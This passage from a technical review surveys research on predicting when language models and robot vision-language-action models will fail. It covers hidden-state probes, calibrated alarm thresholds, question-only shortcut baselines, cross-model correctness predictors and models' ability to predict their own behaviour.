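Kirin also used the repeated passes to see when information about answer quality appears. He trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers, where guessing would succeed 28% of the time. At layer 8, accuracy was 40% on the first pass, 56% on the second and 63% on the third. At two deeper layers, a probe trained on the last pass did about as well on the first pass as one trained on the first pass, so the first pass seems to contain a weaker form of the same signal.

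### From warning to repair

Accurately predicting a failure often does not help the model fix its answer. Kirin pushed hidden states along directions taken from probes and found no consistent improvement in the answers. Yuan and colleagues blended hidden states from right attempts into wrong ones, and blending at equal strength reduced the smaller model's accuracy to zero. Luo and colleagues had a model ask a question and rewrite a step whenever their probe predicted failure, but this was about as likely to make a right attempt wrong as to fix a wrong one.

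Asking the model to redo a single sum was safer but rarely worked. The detector that Sun and colleagues built flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. With the best prompts, the model corrected 21 of the wrong steps and changed none of the right ones.

A system can instead stop an attempt or pass it to a stronger model. An early score is then useful mainly because it comes early. Kirin found that once four attempts at a question had finished, his early probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that included how well the attempts' answers agreed.

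### Predicting a robot's failure

A robot cannot always try again after a failure, for example when it has dropped and broken a glass. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure probe for models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each step, the probe averages the frozen model's features for each camera and for the instruction. A small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, combines these averages into a failure score. This adds 0.12 milliseconds to a 400-millisecond step.

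To get labels, the researchers had Gemini watch videos of the attempts and mark when each failure began, defined as the moment when the decisive mistake becomes visible or when a person would take over from a stuck robot. They compared four ways of labelling the steps of failed attempts. Steps in successful attempts always counted as success.

The table shows results on LIBERO-X, a set of simulated tasks. Each score is the average percentage of failures caught before they began, taken over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score at most about 20.

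| Steps labelled as failure | New tasks | New combinations of familiar elements | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps before the failure; later ones left out | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| All steps, before and after | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| The last 2.4 seconds before the failure; later steps left out | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| The last 2.4 seconds before it and all steps after | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |

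The first two rows differ only in whether training includes the steps after the failure. Including them cut the score on new skills by almost half. Podolinsky and colleagues argue that the probe then learns what a failed attempt looks like, such as an object lying on the floor, which doesn't help predict a failure before it happens. On LIBERO-10, another simulated benchmark, the choice of labels mattered less, and labelling every step did slightly better on unseen tasks for one of the two robot models.

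With the best labels, the probe was much less accurate on unseen LIBERO-X tasks than on new attempts at familiar ones, where it scored about 67 to 68. A simpler method, which measures how close the current features are to those of past failures and successes, dropped far more, from 71.2 on familiar tasks to 15.9 on unseen ones in the new-skills test. SAFE, an earlier probe trained on every step, scored 30.1 on new skills. On a real robot arm, the new probe barely beat SAFE on unseen tasks, 25.8 to 25.1.

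Task difficulty could also inflate these scores. An alarm at the first step counts as early detection, so a probe could do well by flagging hard tasks before the robot moves. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task would show how much the probe learns from the robot's movements.

### Setting the alarm

An alarm threshold must limit false alarms and still catch failures. Podolinsky and colleagues test 181 thresholds on separate calibration attempts and accept one only with strong statistical evidence that it meets both targets. For example, with 80 successful calibration attempts and a false-alarm limit of 20%, a threshold may raise at most 6 false alarms. If no threshold passes, the method doesn't return one.

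The method was tested on 14 splits of LIBERO-X, with a limit of 20% false alarms and a target of catching 35% of failures early. It found a threshold in seven splits. On familiar tasks, it met both targets in all seven. On unseen tasks, it met the false-alarm limit in five and the detection target in four. A standard method that controls only false alarms met its limit on unseen tasks in three of the 14 splits. This comparison favours the method that controls both, because it gave no threshold in the splits where the targets were hardest to support. The formal guarantee covers only attempts like those used for calibration.

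The two targets also give a minimum for the chance that an alarm is right. If a share π of attempts fail, the false-alarm limit is α and the detection target is β, then

P(failure given an alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

About 58% of the LIBERO-X attempts failed, so the targets guarantee that at least 71% of alarms are correct. For a robot that fails in only 5% of attempts, the same targets would guarantee just 8%, and most alarms could be false. In a few demonstrations, pausing the robot after an alarm and nudging its arm or camera towards the target led to success, but the researchers did not measure how often this works.

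## Can another model predict the errors equally well?

A correctness head takes its base model's hidden states as input, but those states may not be necessary for predicting the model's errors. To test this, researchers can give a peer model the same questions and train a head on the peer's features with the same correctness labels. If the base model's features contain private information about its own success, its own head should predict its errors better than the peer's head does. If the two heads do equally well, the useful information was probably available to any capable model given the question.

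Earlier comparisons gave little sign of private information. The two Anthropic models from 2022 had at most a small advantage in predicting their own answers, and Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA did. But neither comparison separates the effect of private information from the effects of question difficulty and the predictor's strength.

### What the question gives away

A head can appear to detect what a model knows when it only recognises question types. Suppose a model knows none of the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and 100 open ones. It guesses, and gets 50 of the yes-or-no questions right and none of the open ones. A head that gives every yes-or-no question the same score, and every open question the same lower score, would have an AUROC of 0.83.

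The subject of a question can have the same effect if the model is strong in science and weak in history. An incomplete answer key can too. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and the head may learn to predict errors on questions about people's fields.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measure how well a head could predict errors using only such shortcuts. They pass each question through sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and train a small network on its output to predict whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. The encoder's features contain nothing about Llama, and the encoder is too small to hold much factual knowledge, so the network's predictions must come mostly from the wording of the question. They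 then compare the network's AUROC with that of a probe on Llama's own hidden states.

They repeated the comparison after removing some shortcuts. They took two-choice questions out of HotpotQA and Mintaka, and regrouped Mintaka, ParaRel and Explain so that the test questions covered subjects absent from training. Explain asks for long answers, and the other three ask for short facts.

| Dataset | Original, sBERT | Original, Llama probe | Shortcuts reduced, sBERT | Shortcuts reduced, Llama probe |
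|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.576 | 0.703 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.616 | 0.728 |
| HotpotQA | 0.684 | 0.806 | 0.554 | 0.732 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.619 | 0.686 |

The effect was largest on ParaRel, where Llama's accuracy in many subjects was close to 0% or 100%. sBERT came within 0.062 of the probe there without access to Llama. Both scores dropped sharply on new subjects, so the probe had also relied on the subject of the question.

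The probe still beat sBERT on all four datasets after the changes. Its lead grew on ParaRel and HotpotQA, stayed about the same on Mintaka and more than halved on Explain. But a simpler score beat the probe on the three short-answer datasets. To compute it, Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and averaged its highest probabilities for the first token. The score reached 0.755 on the altered Mintaka and 0.731 on the altered ParaRel. Because it contains so little information about the question, it relies on few shortcuts that stop working when the subject changes.

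Seo and colleagues treat the probe's lead over sBERT as a measure of self-awareness, which is probably too generous. For example, a large model's hidden states can reflect that a question is about an obscure person, which a tiny encoder may miss. Another large model could also recognise this, so the information isn't unique to Llama. A different model of similar size is therefore a stricter comparison.

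### One predictor for many models

*Generalized Correctness Models* reports such a comparison between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Both models answered MMLU questions in their own words, and a judge model with the answer key graded the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to predict its own grades and, separately, the other model's grades.

When the predictors saw only the question, Llama predicted its own grades with 69.35% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 69.0%. Always predicting "right" would score about 66%, because Llama gets about that share of the questions right, so AUROC is more informative than accuracy here.

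| Predictor | Llama's grades, question only | Qwen's grades, question only | Llama's grades, answer shown | Qwen's grades, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.728 | 0.737 | 0.775 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.703 | 0.720 | 0.804 | 0.791 |

Given only the question, Llama predicted both models' grades better than Qwen did, by 0.025 on its own grades and 0.017 on Qwen's. If each model has the same advantage in predicting its own grades, that advantage is half the difference between these leads, or 0.004. The remaining 0.021 of Llama's lead on its own grades is its general lead as a predictor.

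Showing the answer reversed the order. Qwen was ahead of Llama by 0.029 on Llama's answers and level with it on Qwen's own. The researchers attribute this to Qwen knowing the material better, since it gets 72% of MMLU right. The same calculation now gives each model a disadvantage of 0.014 on its own answers, possibly because the gap in knowledge that led a model to a wrong answer also makes it harder for the model to reject that answer. Differences this small could also be partly due to chance.

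If predictors don't need private information, a single predictor could learn from many models' records. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on graded answers from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using about 10,000 answers from each. For comparison, they trained separate copies of Qwen3 8B, each on one model's answers. The table gives AUROC on new MMLU questions.

| Model whose answers are judged | Predictor trained on that model only | Predictor trained on eight models |
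|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini (not one of the eight) | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3 32B (not one of the eight) | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The third row is the most direct evidence that a predictor doesn't need self-knowledge. Qwen3 8B predicted its own correctness better after training on seven other models' answers as well as its own. On the two models it had never seen, the predictor trained on eight models did at least as well as predictors trained on those two models.

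Some of its lead came from training for about eight times as many steps as each separate predictor. When the researchers trained both kinds of predictor until they began to overfit, the gap for Llama shrank from 0.033 to 0.018.

The researchers also removed parts of the input to see what the predictor relied on. On Llama's answers, the eight-model predictor had an AUROC of 0.781 from the question alone, 0.852 when it also saw the letter of the chosen option, and 0.890 with the full response. They attribute the first gain to the predictor's knowledge of the subject and the second to phrasing, such as "I believe the answer is 4" instead of "4". But the full responses averaged 198 tokens and often included reasoning steps, so the second gain may also have come from the predictor checking those steps.

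The name of the model that wrote the answer mattered little. When the predictor saw only the question and the chosen letter, training it without the name lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847, although accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points.

The predictor could also follow changes in a model that it had not trained on. Storing Llama's weights in four bits instead of sixteen changed whether it answered correctly on 20% of questions, though its overall accuracy fell by less than one point. The eight-model predictor scored 0.897 on the compressed model's answers because it read those new answers. A prediction based on Llama's old record would have missed many of the changes.

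Transfer to a new dataset was weaker, but only in calibration. A predictor trained on MMLU ranked Llama's TriviaQA answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, with AUROCs of 0.896 and 0.895. The MMLU-trained predictor had a calibration error of 10.5%, against 2.3% for the other, and an accuracy of 82.8%, against 84.4%. Recalibrating its scores on 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded answers, cut the calibration error to 3.1% and raised accuracy to 84.4%. A developer might therefore need only a small graded sample to adapt such a predictor to a new set of questions.

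### Questions on which the models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues argue that comparisons on all questions can hide private information. Different models often succeed and fail on the same questions, so a signal that predicts one model's success also predicts another's.

Suppose models A and B answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 500, both are wrong on 300, only A is right on 100 and only B is right on 100. A score that perfectly identifies which questions B gets right, and contains no other information about A, predicts A's success with an AUROC of 0.79. A probe on B's features could therefore match a probe on A's by using B's private information. But on the 200 questions where only one model is right, the same score has an AUROC of 0, because A is right exactly when B is wrong.

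Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested probes on the questions where the two models' results differed. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. For each model, they trained linear probes on its hidden state at the end of the question, at every fifth layer. They also trained the same kind of probe on the other models' features and on those of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that turns text into a list of numbers.

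They trained the probes on all questions and used the disagreements only for testing. If they had trained on the disagreements, where one model succeeds exactly when the other fails, a probe on B's features could have learned to detect B's success and reverse the score. This would predict A's success perfectly on those questions without any information about A. Training on all questions prevents the reversal because, across the full set, A usually succeeds when B does.

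The table shows how much higher each model's own probe scored than the best outside probe, in AUROC averaged over layers. A negative number means the outside probe scored higher.

| Model | Factual, all questions | Factual, disagreements | Mathematics, all questions | Mathematics, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.017 to 0.021 | 0.023 to 0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
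| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.012 to 0.002 | 0.018 to 0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to 0.012 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | 0.015 to 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

On all questions, only Gemma's own probe had a clear lead, and only on facts. That lead alone would be weak evidence of private information, since Gemma's features were usually also the best outside features for predicting the other two models' errors. On the factual disagreements, each model's own probe did best on all three datasets, and every lead was statistically significant. Better general features in one model cannot explain why all three models' own probes led.

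The leads are small. Ashuach and colleagues describe them as about 5%, meaning that the model's own probe closed about 5% of the gap to a perfect AUROC. Gemma's lead of 0.034 on TriviaQA, the largest in the table, is a rise from about 0.50 to 0.53. These figures are averages over layers, which understate what the best probe could do. When Ashuach and colleagues used the best layer instead and added a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as another outside source, the three models' leads on factual disagreements were between 0.030 and 0.081.

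The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. A probe on B's features learns to use B's private signal, which helps on most questions but pushes it toward the wrong prediction whenever the models disagree. Some of the lead therefore comes from this signal lowering the outside probe's accuracy. That effect still requires some private information, but it means the lead overstates what a user would gain from reading the base model's own features. For Llama and Qwen on ordinary factual questions, that gain was about zero.

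The advantage on facts was close to zero in the early layers and became reliable from about layer 10 to 15. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that this advantage reflects each model's retrieval of facts from memory, which builds up through the layers. Two models trained on different data may have learned different facts about the same minor politician, and the wording of a question does not show which model learned the answer.

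For mathematics, they suggest that the difficulty lies in the problem itself, so any model can detect it. The evidence is better for MATH, where each pair of models had more than 2,500 disagreements, than for the school problems in GSM1K, where each pair had between 142 and 216.

Much of the signal came from the words in the question. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes on the base model kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing on factual questions and 76% on MATH. Words such as "eigenvalue" identify the topic of a mathematics problem and give some indication of its difficulty. On GSM1K the probes fell to chance, since the nouns in a problem about a savings account give little information about the calculation.

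### Errors built on familiar associations

Information about a model's memory that only the model has access to does not show whether its answer is true. When a model gives a false answer based on a familiar association, such as Istanbul as Turkey's capital, its hidden states look much as they do for correct answers, and Cheang and colleagues found that standard detectors failed on these errors. The hidden states for false answers not based on such associations formed a separate cluster, and those errors were easy to detect.

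A peer could help detect errors that come from familiar associations if it had learned the right fact. It would have to read the answer, because the question about Turkey's capital gives no hint that the first model will say Istanbul. A peer trained on much the same web text may have learned the same false association, and would then be less useful for catching errors that the base model's own head cannot detect.

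### Reading another model's hidden states

A predictor that reads finished answers can use a model's hidden states instead of its written output. The detectors in *Grounding Probes* use a separate model, called the observer, which reads a source text, a question and another model's answer but generates no text. A linear probe takes the observer's hidden states from a middle layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and estimates whether the answer contains anything that the source does not support.

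The researchers trained probes for four observer models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 15,090 human-annotated answers from RAGTruth. On 2,700 test answers from six models, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.879 for the smallest observer to 0.894 for the largest. Asking the same observers directly whether an answer contained unsupported content gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728. The researchers tried just one prompt, however, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

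This method also works for models whose hidden states are private, such as GPT-4. The 14-billion-parameter observer's accuracy varied with the model that wrote the answer.

| Model that wrote the answer | Answers with unsupported content | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.865 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.916 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.842 |
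| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.886 |

These six figures average 0.857, below the 0.894 for all the answers together. Differences in error rates between the models raise the combined score, just as differences between RAGTruth's tasks do.

The training set included answers from all six models, so the researchers also retrained the probes without one model's answers. In the strictest version, they also removed the test texts from training, because RAGTruth gives every source text to all six models. AUROC fell by an average of 0.003, with an interval across the six models from a fall of 0.018 to a rise of 0.013. A probe trained on some models' answers can therefore judge another model's answers almost as well, at least among these six models from 2023.

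These results do not show that an observer's features are as good as those of the model that wrote the answer, because the researchers did not train a probe on the writing model under the same conditions. The task also suits an observer, because the observer can read both the source and the answer to judge whether one supports the other. A trivia question comes with no source, so an observer that lacks the fact would have much less information for judging the answer. An answer can also be faithful to a source that is wrong, and these probes would not be expected to flag it.

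### Predicting behaviour and predicting correctness

The clearest evidence that models have private information comes from tests in which they predict their own behavior rather than their own correctness. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of the word it would write next after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". Models were also asked whether a number they gave would be even, or whether they would choose the option that brought in more money.

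The researchers fine-tuned each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same examples and tested both on new kinds of prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy, predicting itself | Accuracy, other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

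Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability cannot explain the gap. More data would probably not have closed it, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one point, so the effect is not equally strong in all models.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it to predict the change. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorised facts about its earlier answers, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

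They suggest that a model does this by simulation, with its earlier layers computing the answer it would give and its later layers working out the requested property of that answer. They did not test this mechanism directly, but it would explain why a peer has trouble making the same prediction. The peer's layers compute the peer's own answer, so if one model would answer "Fuji" and the other "Kilimanjaro", the peer would predict the wrong second letter.

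Simulation helps less with predicting correctness, which depends on the world as well as on the model. A model that correctly predicts it will output "Istanbul" as the capital of Turkey still needs the information that the capital is Ankara to predict the error, and if it had that information, it would probably not output "Istanbul".

Predicting from the question whether the base model will be correct requires predicting both its answer and the true answer. The base model has an advantage in predicting its own answer, while a more knowledgeable peer has an advantage in predicting the true one. The base model loses its advantage when both models can read its answer, which may be why Qwen then overtook Llama in predicting whether Llama's answers were correct.

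Simulation may also help explain why Ashuach and colleagues found an advantage on facts but not on mathematics. A model can compute a name of one or two tokens while it reads the question, but it can't work through a long solution that way. Binder and colleagues found the same limit when models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Repeating the test on disagreements with the answers included would help check this explanation. If the advantage on facts comes from predicting the answer, the advantage should shrink or disappear once the peer is given the answer.
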